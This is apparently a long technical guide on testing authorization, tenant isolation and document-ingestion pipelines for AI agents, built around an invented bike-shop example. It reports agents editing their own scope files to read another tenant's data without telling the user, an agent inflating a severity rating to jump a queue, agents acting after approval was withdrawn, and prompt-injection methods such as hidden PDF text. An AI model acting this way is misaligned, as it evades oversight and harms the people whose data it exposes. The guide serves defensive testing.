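Suppose the shop's harness offers its staff's agent a refund tool. The harness limits what the model can call by choosing which tools to offer. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating. Capability gating doesn't determine whether a particular clerk may refund €40 on order 4417, which takes per-call authorization, a check that this principal may make this call with these argument values.

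Many systems also check each call against a schema, which specifies the form its values must take. A schema can reject a refund of "forty" because the amount has to be a number, but it will accept any well-formed account number, including one that belongs to a thief.

Per-call authorization also needs to rely on data the model can't influence. If the agent looks up which payout accounts are trusted, the injected text that changed the account number may also change the list. In Mellafe Zuvic's design, people write the list of permitted accounts and the spending limits, and no model output can alter them.

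### The confused deputy

Siu and colleagues give a formal definition of the confused deputy. Let R be the set of permissions, where (x, r) ∈ R means that x may access resource r. An agent a is a confused deputy for a user u if three conditions hold:

(u, r) ∉ R, (a, r) ∈ R, and a accesses r on behalf of u

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the database checks the agent's permission and returns the salaries. The employee can get them this way without stealing a password or logging in as someone else.

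Testers need a more detailed version of R, because a clerk may be allowed to read an order but not refund it. Each permission should name a principal, an action, an object and any limit on the values.

Prompt injection creates a related problem that this definition doesn't cover. Suppose a clerk named Mira may refund order 4417, and a fraudster's checkout note tells her agent to refund it. A check of Mira's permissions passes because she, unlike the fraudster, may issue the refund. Mellafe Zuvic uses "confused deputy" for this case too. Preventing the refund requires a permission tied to the task. If Mira asked only for a delivery date, the agent should hold a read-only credential. A system can get user permissions right and task permissions wrong, so the tester has to check both.

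### The same request with different credentials

A mock that answers every call can show only that the agent attempted an action, not whether the deployed shop would have refused it. A refusal depends on several parts working together. Mira's login produces a token that identifies her. The harness has to attach that token, or one derived from it, to the tool call. The tool server has to verify the token, look up Mira's role and who handles the order, and apply the refund rule to the amount. If the harness uses its own account instead, every later check will work correctly but will apply to the harness's account rather than Mira's.

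In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much the credential matters by holding the model's request fixed. The experiment used five small open models and 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model read an injected instruction, the software saved the model's next tool call and sent the identical call to the service under several authorization schemes, resetting the data each time. One scheme used a token that permitted everything, and the others allowed only the actions and resources the task needed.

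The models were equally compromised under every authorization scheme. They chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of those calls. With each of the three narrower schemes, it carried out none of them, and it didn't refuse any of the 2,463 calls that the task permitted.

The zeros are expected, because a correctly programmed rule should refuse what it forbids. The broad token's results are more useful to testers, because 405 of the 2,054 forbidden calls, about a fifth, failed even with that token, for reasons unrelated to authorization. The other 1,649 succeeded. A tester who ran only the narrow schemes would have wrongly credited the access rules with stopping all 2,054.

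A test can show a protection's benefit only if it includes the attack the protection was built to stop. One of the narrower schemes also tied each token to its holder, so that a thief couldn't use it. It stopped no more attacks than the simplest scheme, because no attack in the main experiment involved a stolen token. Hagverdiyev tested that protection separately with eight scripted cases, including a stolen token presented without its key.

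### When a mocked backend is enough

Some authorization tests don't need a real service to receive the agent's tool calls. Mellafe Zuvic asked whether agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which companies build harnesses, check argument values before they run a tool. The answer depends only on the framework, so everything behind it can be a mock.

The audit covered specific versions of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three restrict which tools the model can call. None has a default check on each call's argument values that fails closed, meaning that it refuses the call if the rule is missing or the check breaks. LangChain finds the tool the model named, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but this code can't reliably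 block it. LangChain also offers a human approval step, which developers have to add themselves. Stripe's toolkit lets a company restrict the permitted actions and the key's permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and currency the model chose.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. The shop's backend was a mock, but LangChain's own code handled the call and executed the change. An added authorization check blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the approved list. A similar demonstration worked on LlamaIndex. Neither demonstration ran a model, so the results don't depend on how susceptible a model is to injection.

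This shows that the frameworks don't stop such a call by default. It doesn't show that a given company's agent is vulnerable, because a developer may have put a check inside the tool, or the real payment service might refuse the new account. The finding about Stripe is based on reading its public code, and the audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by replacing the model with a script and watching which calls the framework executed. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization. They work for a company that sells an authorization product, but anyone can repeat the check because the frameworks are public. They rate the July 2026 version of the MCP standard somewhat better. It restricts each token to one server, but doesn't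 require an agent to pass on narrower rights when it delegates work to another agent.

### One caller's authorization, reused for another

The audit concerns a missing check. A harder flaw to find is a server that reuses one user's authorization for another user's request. Suppose Mira's manager logs in to the shop's MCP server, and the server stores the resulting authorization. Mira then connects and requests a refund that only the manager may issue. If the server relies on the stored authorization without checking who sent the request, the refund goes through.

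Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, and searched for it in the source code of 6,137 MCP servers. Their program finds each tool, traces the paths from a tool call to sensitive operations such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for an authorization check on those paths. The code alone doesn't always show whether a server has this flaw, because the same line may consult an authorization granted to the current caller or to an earlier one. In unclear cases, the program runs the server, calls the tool and checks whether the call succeeds under the authorization already in place.

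It flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. The true share could be higher or lower, for several reasons:

- **The denominator.** The percentages in the paper's breakdown imply that it covers only about 5,400 servers. The same 2,846 would be 53% of those.
- **Different flaws.** The total includes 1,279 servers with tools that have no authorization check at all, which is a simpler problem than reuse. Some servers have both problems. From the published counts, between 1,567 and 1,881 servers rely on stored or inconsistently applied authorization.
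- **Detection errors.** In a validation sample, the program missed 8–10% of the authorization it should have found. A missed check can make a safe server look insecure.
- **Reachability.** An attacker also has to be able to call the server. A program that runs on one person's laptop and accepts no outside connections may store a login without giving anyone else access.

In a separate study of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found that 8 (about 9%) had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. This gives some idea of how often the problem is severe. The rate is far below 46.4%, but the smaller study used a higher bar for harm and covered a different set of projects.

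A test with only one user can't reveal this flaw, however realistic the server is, because the stored authorization always belongs to that user. A mock that receives the user's name as an argument can't reveal it either, because it stores no login that could be used for the wrong person.

Mocks also tend to start with a valid token, so they skip the process of obtaining one. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without any login. Most of those the researchers sampled seemed to be demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. The researchers also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way for a program to get limited access to a user's account, and found at least one flaw in the login process of every server. The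 119 aren't a random sample, since the researchers needed servers that register new clients automatically and had to exclude 316 behind strict company controls. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a login works just because it follows a standard.

### Real tools with the privileges already granted

*GrantBox* is a test environment that gives agents real tools and privileges. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected it to ten working MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases, email and files. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and gave each malicious one a plausible reason. Four models then carried out the ordinary requests, with malicious ones injected as they worked.

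The average attack success rate was 84.80%. The rate was 90.55% when agents chose each step as they went and 79.05% when they wrote a plan first, though planning didn't help DeepSeek-v3. The attacks were deliberately persuasive, and the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest, so the average doesn't estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed.

The 84.80% result is evidence that these models will often misuse authority they already have. It doesn't measure how often access controls failed, because the agents held the necessary privileges from the start and the researchers added no defences. A database that deletes a table for a caller with permission to do so is working as configured. The paper also doesn't specify whether a success required actual damage or only a call that would cause it.

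For testing enforcement, real tools with unlimited privileges are therefore little better than a mock that approves everything. GrantBox could still help, because it records the requests its servers send to outside services, including authorization steps. A tester could resend the harmful calls with the narrow credential the agent should have had, as Hagverdiyev did.

### The smallest faithful setup

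An authorization test needs the deployed versions of the login service, the harness code that passes on identity, the tool server, the roles, the ownership records and the policy rules. Everything after the last check can be a mock that records what it receives. The orders and customers can be invented, as long as the fields the rules use, such as the responsible clerk, have the same structure as in production.

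The test also needs at least three users. In the shop, Mira and Jonas are clerks, who may read the orders they handle and refund up to €50 on each, once. Lea is a trainee, who may read the orders she handles but can't issue refunds. Each handles one order. With three users, three orders and two actions, there are 18 possible calls, and the policy permits five:

| | Order 4417 (Mira's) | Order 4418 (Jonas's) | Order 4419 (Lea's) |
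|---|---|---|---|
| **Mira, clerk** | Read: yes. Refund €40: yes | Read: no. Refund: no | Read: no. Refund: no |
| **Jonas, clerk** | Read: no. Refund: no | Read: yes. Refund €40: yes | Read: no. Refund: no |
| **Lea, trainee** | Read: no. Refund: no | Read: no. Refund: no | Read: yes. Refund: no |

The permitted calls matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a server that refuses every call, or is switched off, still gets 13 of the 18 right. When Jonas can read order 4418 and Mira can't, the tester knows that the record exists and that the server refused Mira for a reason specific to her.

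The test includes two clerks to reveal a missing ownership check. A server that checks only roles will wrongly allow ten calls, including Mira's refund on Jonas's order. If the test had only one clerk and her own order, the same server would look correct.

Lea is assigned an order of her own so that the test can reveal a missing role check. If the server checks who handles an order but not that person's role, it gets exactly one of the 18 calls wrong, by allowing Lea's refund on order 4419. If Lea had no order of her own, the ownership check would refuse all her refunds, and the missing role check would go undetected.

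Some flaws depend on amounts, timing or earlier calls, so they need cases outside the grid. Suppose a manager can approve a single refund above the €50 limit:

| Call | Expected result | Likely flaw otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody without a token reads order 4417 | Refuse | The server doesn't identify callers |
| Mira reads order 4417 with an expired token | Refuse | The server ignores expiry dates |
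| Jonas reads order 4418, then Mira tries to | Allow, then refuse | The server reuses Jonas's authorization |
| Mira refunds €40 on order 4417 twice | Allow, then refuse | The server keeps no record of refunds |
| Mira refunds €80 without approval | Refuse | Nothing checks the amount |
| Mira refunds €80 with approval for €80 | Allow | The approval process is broken |
| Mira refunds €90 with approval for €80 | Refuse | The approval isn't tied to the amount |
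| Mira refunds €80 after the manager withdraws approval | Refuse | The server doesn't recheck approvals |

The tester should reset the data between rows, or an earlier refund may cause a later refusal. After each refusal, the tester should also check that the order hasn't changed and that the log records the rule that applied.

A script can make all these calls in seconds, and it should send each one by two routes. In the first, the script takes the model's place and passes the call to the harness, to test whether the user's identity still reaches the tool server. In the second, it sends the call directly to the tool server with the user's token. If the harness refuses Mira's call but the server accepts it, only the harness is checking authorization, and anyone who can reach the server can bypass that check.

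Testing an agent that delegates work also requires a case in which the agent receiving the work attempts something outside its part of the task. Testing isolation between organizations also requires a second company's data.

### Approvals that no longer apply

The last row in the table is a useful test only if the manager withdraws approval after the harness has accepted it and before the server acts on it. If the manager withdraws it before Mira's agent starts, the harness may notice and never send the refund.

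*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for vulnerabilities, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five cases, an approval still applied after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewrite of the approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't displayed. LangChain's approval step and the coding agent OpenHands also don't check an approval again when the tool runs.

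Ordinary benchmarks can count a task as a success even when the agent acted after its permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. In 13 of 15 runs without protection, the agent made the change anyway, and the official scorer gave full credit because it checks only the final database.

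Checking each fact separately isn't enough either. Suppose the manager approves a large refund while the order's status is "lost". The status changes to "delivered", and the manager approves the refund again for the updated record, then withdraws that second approval. A server might check separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval matches the current record. The first approval satisfies the first check and the withdrawn one satisfies the second, so both checks pass although no valid approval covers the refund. Santos-Grueiro describes this pattern and gives a machine-checked proof that separate checks can accept such a combination.

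The expected result also depends on the design. Some systems issue short-lived permissions that remain valid until they expire, even after somebody withdraws the original approval. The tester should find out the longest permitted delay between withdrawal and loss of access, and test just after it.

### What the matrix can't catch

A system can pass every test case and still let an agent do harm with calls that the policy permits, such as issuing a refund that a fraudster requested in a checkout note.

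*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) shows a similar limit. In one simulation, two agents each handled a security incident and competed for the same slot in a queue. A monitor blocked every attempt by one agent to act on the other's incident, which prevented most of the missed deadlines. But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to jump the queue, and in one run this caused the other agent to miss its deadline. The monitor in that run was a language model, but a monitor with fixed rules would also have allowed the exaggeration, because the agent changed only its own record.

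### Errors that spoil authorization tests

Running every test with one administrator key causes false alarms, but it can also hide real faults. All 18 calls in the grid succeed with that key, so a tester who tries only the five permitted ones will see nothing wrong. However, if a company's deployed agent uses one powerful key for everyone, the test should use that key too, and the 13 forbidden calls that succeed are real vulnerabilities.

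Someone who copies the policy into a mock by hand usually writes the expected results too, so the two agree even if both misstate the deployed rule. The copy also goes out of date when somebody edits the original, and it omits the original's programming errors. For example, an early version of Mellafe Zuvic's own authorization check was meant to reject refunds above a maximum, but software has a special value meaning "not a number", and every comparison with it is false, so a refund of that amount got through. A suite of 48 hostile inputs exposed the error in the real code, whereas a mock with a correctly written limit would have passed the same suite.

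Testers also sometimes count a model's refusal as access control. Kanchi kept agents' permissions the same and changed only how the software presented their options. In a competitive setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's work in none of 52 runs when the menu didn't list that action, although the tool was available, and in all 52 when the menu listed the action and its payoff. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that access control was preventing interference.

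Newer models behave better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of 100 runs. However, about 88% of their stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned that the work belonged to someone else, so they might not decline a forbidden action that seems harmless. A model can also act without authorization because nobody told it that an approval or condition had changed. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments on unprotected services, Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 tasks with an unauthorized change when it wasn't told, and none when it received a notice.

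Whether agents stay within their assigned authority is worth measuring in its own right. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces *AuthorizationBench*, which measures this separately from whether any harm follows. But if the model declines to make a forbidden call, so that no call leaves the harness, the authorization check never runs. The tester should record that result as "not attempted" and have a script send the forbidden call so that the check runs.

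## Boundaries between tenants

Mira, Jonas and Lea all work for one company, but many companies rent their agent from a provider that serves hundreds of customers with the same software and often the same database. Each customer is a tenant, and tenants must not see each other's data.

Suppose the online shop sells bicycles and rents its support agent from such a provider, and a bookshop rents the same agent. When a clerk at the bicycle shop lists open orders, the database query should include a filter that keeps only the bicycle shop's rows. If a programmer forgets the filter, a mock that holds only the bicycle shop's orders still returns the correct rows. The test can't detect the mistake because the mock contains no other tenant's data.

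### Where the service keeps tenants apart

| Place | What keeps tenants apart | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A signed token lists the tenants its holder may access | The service trusts a tenant name from elsewhere in the request |
| Tool arguments | The tool server checks the tenant the model names against the credential | The credential covers several tenants, and the model names the wrong one |
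| Query filter | Each database query keeps only the permitted rows | A new tool omits the filter |
| Search index | The search excludes other tenants' documents | The search returns whatever matches best |
| Cache | The label on each stored answer includes the tenant | The bookshop asks for its order 4417 and gets the bicycle shop's |
| Agent memory | Each saved fact carries its owner's name, and retrieval checks it | One shop's agent retrieves another shop's fact |
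| Background jobs | Each queued task carries its tenant | An export runs with the previous task's tenant |

A service needs all of these protections because data can reach the agent by several routes. For example, a correct database filter doesn't help if the answer comes from the cache, because the query never runs.

### The Asana incident

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server that let AI assistants such as ChatGPT read and manage customers' projects. Asana's documentation page, *MCP Server*, called it an experimental beta. On 4 June, the company discovered a bug that could have exposed one organization's data to MCP users in other organizations, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug seems to have been there since the release.

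The status updates copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) described the server as "undergoing maintenance" on 5 June. They reported a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

The notice said that the exposure stayed within each MCP user's permissions and didn't result from a hack. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another organization's data. Asana attributed the exposure to a "bug in our code". Security vendors' more specific explanations are speculation.

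Testers therefore can't determine from the incident which component to make realistic. It does show that this kind of fault can remain in a live product for about a month, and a test with only one organization's data could not have revealed it.

### When every check passes

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies a hotel-management service in which one person may be responsible for several hotels. In the usual design, a tool takes a hotel number as an argument, and the server checks that the caller's credential covers that hotel. This works for an ordinary program because only its code determines which hotel number it sends. But when an agent calls the tool, a language model generates the number, so any text in the model's input can influence it.

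Let E(p) be the set of tenants covered by the credential of principal p. An attacker who controls the model can then reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t in E(p)

In other words, the attacker can read the data of every tenant on the credential, even if the user is working on only one.

The researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The credential covered three hotels, and the agent was working for one of them. In some trials, the user made an ordinary-sounding request for another hotel's figures, supposedly to prepare a comparison. Other trials used blatant attacks, such as a fake system directive or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. The results for the ordinary-sounding request were:

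| Tool | Trials | Agent tried to read another hotel's data | Agent got the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked against the credential | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12 |
| Hotel argument, plus an instruction to stay with one hotel | 33 | 0 | 0 |

With the hotel argument, the server answered all 26 attempts. The credential covered the other hotel, so none of the server's checks malfunctioned. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using authority that was valid but broader than its task. The server also answered all 46 attempts that followed blatant attacks.

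Whether an agent tried depended on the model and the wording. Claude Opus 5 ignored all 26 blatant attacks on this version of the tool but complied with the ordinary-sounding request in all 18 trials. Three GPT-5.6 models declined both kinds.

Telling Claude to stay with one hotel reduced its attempts from 18 out of 18 to none out of 18. The other 15 trials with this instruction show little about its effect, because they used the GPT-5.6 models, which had declined without it. The researchers didn't test the instruction together with the ordinary-sounding request on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which had obeyed the fake directive every time.

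It's debatable whether the 26 reads were breaches. Somebody who manages three hotels may have a good reason to compare them, and the paper's formal goal requires only that results stay within the tenants on the credential, which all 26 reads did. A company therefore has to decide whether a call may read any tenant on the credential or only the one the user is currently working on, since a call that is correct under the first rule can be a leak under the second.

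Removing the hotel argument enforces the narrower boundary only if something else ties the session to one hotel. The experiment's software did this, but the production system filters by all the hotels in the credential, so it enforces only the wider boundary.

### Agents that changed their own scope

The tool without a hotel argument never accepted a call that named another hotel, but agents still got another hotel's data in 12 of the 56 trials. The test software kept the current hotel in a plain file, and these agents had a command line that could write files. In five trials the agent created a new file naming the other hotel, and in seven it edited the existing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13. None of the agents mentioned it in their replies.

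Command-line access made this possible, but not every model used it this way. Baig and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on this version of the tool 15 times with a command line and 15 times without, and the model never changed its scope.

The 12 leaks are probably false positives for the production system, which keeps the list of hotels in a signed token. An agent can't alter the token without invalidating the signature. The researchers sent the deployed server seven requests with missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials, and it refused them all. They didn't include a control with a valid token.

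The same 12 leaks could be real in another company's system. Removing the argument from the tool achieves little if the agent can edit a file, a setting or a session record that determines its tenant. The test therefore needs to use the same form of credential as the deployed system and give the agent the same access to files and commands.

The trials also show that testers can draw wrong conclusions from logs. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar file names, so it found the five new files but missed the seven edits. Some agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, so the log recorded their actions under that trial. It is safer to assign each run a tenant in advance and search everything the agent receives for other tenants' canaries.

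### Faults in real data

Baig and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that runs the hotel system, also examined its production database. They found patterns that someone inventing test data would probably not include.

**Some records refer to another tenant's records.** Queries often combine two tables, such as reservations and customers. If a query filters only the reservations by hotel, it can return another hotel's customer record. This happens when a returning guest whose record came from hotel A books at hotel B. In the worst case, 15.72% of one table's rows referred to another tenant's record, and every such record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Another reference from the same table crossed between tenants in only 0.0014% of rows. In invented data, each hotel's reservations usually refer only to its own guests, so the faulty query returns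 the right answer and the test passes.

In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had an empty tenant field. The deployed filter hides these rows from everyone, so an agent that counts records will give the wrong total. A filter that treated an empty field as "shared" would instead show the rows to every tenant.

A database index lets a query find one tenant's rows without reading the whole table. About a fifth of the tenant columns the agent's tools use had no index. Queries on those columns still return correct results, and they run fast in a test with a few hundred rows, so the slowdown appears only with large tables.

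Where the filter runs also matters. The researchers designed a version in which the database enforces the filter, so a query that bypasses it returns an error. The production system instead applies the filter in one application module, and its database account can read every row. Any code that connects without using that module can read every tenant's data. The test should use the deployed account, since a more restricted one would hide this weakness.

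### Search that ignores ownership

Document search ranks text by how well it matches the query, regardless of who owns it. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured what happens when the software adds no access check. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each on partly overlapping topics, then ran 300 searches in which a user from one tenant looked for another tenant's documents.

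Without the access check, 98–100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the check was applied. The documents and searches were the same, so the check explains the difference. The high leak rate is unsurprising, since an unrestricted search for engineering documents should find them, but it is a useful control because it shows that the searches could detect a leak.

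Prompt injection made little difference. In a separate set of 90 searches with injected instructions, 62–80% returned another tenant's data without the access check, and none did with it. The search service determines whether data leaks, so a script can run this test without a model. The test still needs the real login, which Arceo and Narsing replaced with a mock that only matched each token to a tenant.

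In tests, the access check prevented every leak, whether the agent's loop ran on the server or on the customer's side. But a customer who controls the software could skip a check that runs on their own side, so the tester should also send some searches directly to the search service.

### Leaks between one company's own agents

A company may also want to keep its own agents' data separate. The shop's support agent, for example, may have no reason to read notes that the finance agent saved. This boundary lies inside one tenant, so a leak across it doesn't show that other tenants can see the data.

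Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested such boundaries in MemClaw, a memory service they built. They created four groups of six agents within a single tenant. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for its group and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, which gave 28 permitted searches and 164 forbidden ones.

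The service returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden searches (43.9%) and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones. The searches used a key that covers the whole tenant, and a filter in each request named the searching agent's group. The leaks show that this filter was unreliable, but they don't show that agents exceeded the rights of their own keys. In a second experiment on the same service, agents outside the group found none of the facts in 80 searches, though the leak rate could still be as high as 4.6%. The leak may depend on the content or type of the memory, so testers should try several of each.

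Margalit and colleagues gave agents individual keys to test each agent's own rights. An agent with a low permission level could still open another group's memory if it had the memory's ID, because the service identified the agent correctly but checked only its tenant. After they fixed this, all 36 forbidden attempts failed, while 36 attempts by agents with a higher permission level and 12 within the same group succeeded. Search and direct look-up can therefore have different faults, so each needs its own test.

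The study didn't test leaks between tenants. The paper reports that MemClaw rejects requests for another tenant's data, but all the measurements came from one tenant.

### A test with three small tenants

Most of these boundaries can be tested for the rented support agent with just three invented shops, one selling bicycles, one books and one toys. The shops should share the provider's real database, search index, cache, memory store and job queue, with the same settings as in deployment. Outside services, such as email, can be mocks.

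The shops' records should look alike. Each shop has an order numbered 4417, so a cache that ignores the tenant can return the wrong shop's order. Their checkout notes cover the same topics, so that another shop's notes rank high enough to appear in an unfiltered search. Each shop's data also contains a different canary, such as a street name, so the tester can identify the source of a leak. One customer buys from both the bicycle shop and the bookshop, which tests queries that combine tables.

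The test also needs a user with access to more than one tenant, such as Nora, an accountant for the bicycle shop and the bookshop but not the toy shop.

| Test | Correct result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle clerk opens order 4417, then a book clerk does | Each sees their own shop's order | The cache ignores the tenant |
| A book clerk requests a bicycle order by its internal ID | "Not found" | The look-up doesn't check the tenant |
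| A toy clerk searches for the text of a bicycle order's note | Only toy-shop documents | The search has no tenant filter |
| The bookshop lists orders with customer details | No details that only the bicycle shop holds | The filter covers only one table |
| The bicycle shop's agent saves a fact, then the bookshop's agent asks about it | No answer from the bicycle shop's memory | The memory store doesn't check the owner |
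| Two shops export their orders at the same time | Each file has only its own shop's canary | The job loses track of its tenant |
| Nora asks for the toy shop's orders | Refusal | The server doesn't check the credential |
| Nora is working for the bicycle shop, and a note tells her agent to fetch the bookshop's orders | Refusal, if each session covers one shop | The model can choose the tenant |

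A script can run most of these tests, but the last one should also include runs with the deployed model to measure how often the model follows the note. The tester should try changing another shop's records too, because a service can block reads and still allow cancellations.

Before each forbidden search, the record's owner should run the same search and find the record. Some services add new text to the index in the background, so a search run too early returns nothing, whoever runs it. The search also shouldn't contain the canary, because the agent may repeat it in its reply and appear to have leaked it. Margalit and colleagues avoided this by storing the canary in a separate field and searching for the surrounding text.

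A useful further check is to remove a filter from the test copy and repeat the test. If no canary appears, the test can't detect a leak. Baig and colleagues found that one of their earlier checks recorded the same verdict whatever the query returned.

Testing boundaries between one company's agents requires two groups of agents inside one of the shops, each with its own key and canary.

### Faults that need more data or traffic

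Some faults, such as those caused by reused database connections, won't appear in a test with three small shops and one request at a time. Opening a connection is slow, so many services keep a pool of connections and lend them to one request after another. In some designs, the list of permitted tenants stays attached to the connection. If the service doesn't replace the list between requests, the bookshop's query runs with the bicycle shop's permissions. The query is correct, and nothing unusual may appear in the log.

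The hotel system avoids this risk by opening a new connection for each request. Opening one took 638 milliseconds in the researchers' tests, partly because they were connecting over a remote network. Someone trying to speed up the system later could easily reintroduce connection pooling. A tester can catch the simplest version of the fault by limiting the pool to one connection and alternating requests between shops. To catch faults that occur only when two requests overlap, the tester needs to send many requests in parallel, using the deployed pool settings.

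Search can also behave differently as the index grows. Some systems first retrieve the best matches from all tenants and then discard those the user may not see. Arceo and Narsing measured how often this method still returned the user's own relevant document among the top five results:

| Passages in the index | Relevant document found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

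If other tenants' passages fill the list of matches before the filter runs, almost nothing remains after the filter removes them. No data leaks, but the agent stops finding its own shop's documents. Filtering during the search avoids this. Testers can also overlook a missing filter in a large index because the canary may rank too low to appear, so it makes sense to test for leaks in a small index first and then repeat the searches at production size.

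The number of tenants on one credential can also matter. In the hotel system, a typical query took about 1.1 seconds with 10 hotels but 10 seconds with 15, because the database switched to a less suitable index. Nora's two shops would never trigger this, so the tester should add an invented user with as many tenants as the provider's largest real account.

Testers can find faults in the data itself without making a full copy of production. Baig and colleagues ran their checks on a read-only copy that the company already kept, with scripts that reported only totals and proportions. A provider can do the same to count rows without a tenant, references that cross between tenants, and tenant columns without an index. The tester can then add an invented example of each kind of faulty record to the three shops, so later tests cover it without using customers' data.

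## Realistic documents, messages and web pages

In the shop tests so far, the attack has been a line of text that a mock passes straight to the model. A real customer might send an email with a PDF attached, and several programs would convert, filter and shorten it before the model read it. Other programs then handle the model's reply before it appears on a screen. Any of these programs can stop an attack that works in a plain-text mock, or allow one that wouldn't work there.

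### From the file to the screen

Suppose a customer emails the bicycle shop a complaint with a PDF attached. A parser, also called an extractor, turns the PDF into text, and a sanitizer removes content that looks dangerous. The harness then cuts the text to a maximum length, or splits it into chunks and searches for the ones that match the question. A prompt template places the result in the model's input with a label for its source. The model writes a reply, a filter may edit it, and a client, such as a web page or phone app, displays it.

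| Stage | How the attacker's text can be lost | How it can gain a route |
|---|---|---|
| Original file or message | The mail service rejects the message | The format has places for text that readers don't see |
| Parser | It skips the part of the file with the attack | It extracts text that the page doesn't display |
| Sanitizer | It removes hidden elements or invisible characters | It recognizes one way of writing a link but not another |
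| Truncation or chunking | The attack is past the length limit, or the search doesn't find it | A long message becomes many chunks, and the search may return any of them |
| Prompt template | It labels the text as outside data | It labels a stranger's message as the user's |
| Model | It treats the text as data | It combines the attack with private data from elsewhere in its input |
| Output | A filter removes the link | The reply starts to appear before the filter runs |
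| Client | It displays the link as plain text | It loads an image and so sends a request |

Losses make a plain-text mock too pessimistic, because it reports danger from text that would never arrive. Extra routes make it too optimistic.

Small details, such as the font, can determine how much of a document's text survives. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tried to put 130 different invisible characters into a PDF and extract them again. It recovered 20 with one font and only 2 with another.

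A tester can find out which stage stops an attack by switching the stages off one at a time. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer questions from web content, has separate switches for its sanitizer and for Unicode normalization, which removes invisible and look-alike characters.

### Text that people can't see

Suppose a fraudster wrote the PDF complaint and added a line of white text on a white background, asking the agent to refund the order. Matching the text to the background is the most common way to hide such instructions, according to *PhantomLint* (2025). A clerk who opens the file sees only the complaint, but the parser may ignore colour and extract the hidden line too.

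The parser determines whether the hidden line reaches the model. If it returns only visible text, the attack ends there. If it returns everything, the outcome depends on the model and the later checks, as with a checkout note. A mock assumes one of these parser behaviors when it includes or omits the hidden line.

PDFs allow many such mismatches because they store the instructions for drawing a page separately from the information for extracting its text. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) built 25 kinds of PDF whose extracted text can differ from the visible page. Some contain no hidden text. For example, a font can draw an R while its character table lists the letter as an A. In a two-column layout, a person may read across each row while the parser reads down each column, which can attach a price to the wrong product.

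They tested the 25 kinds on 16 PDF-processing systems and seven commercial AI services. Each kind worked on at least one system, and each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. The results depended mainly on the software that processed the file. The same model could receive different text through a company's web chat and through its API, the interface for other programs. On one web chat, the mismatch failed in short PDFs but worked in longer ones, possibly because the chat switched from page images to extracted text. A tester should therefore upload files of realistic length through the same interface that customers use. The inserted text was a harmless claim rather than an instruction, so these figures measure whether the text reaches the model, not whether the model would obey an instruction.

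Office files have similar problems. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) compared ten extractors with what Word, Excel and PowerPoint display. In 19 places in the files, at least one extractor returned text that people can't see, and in 12 places, at least one dropped text that people can see.

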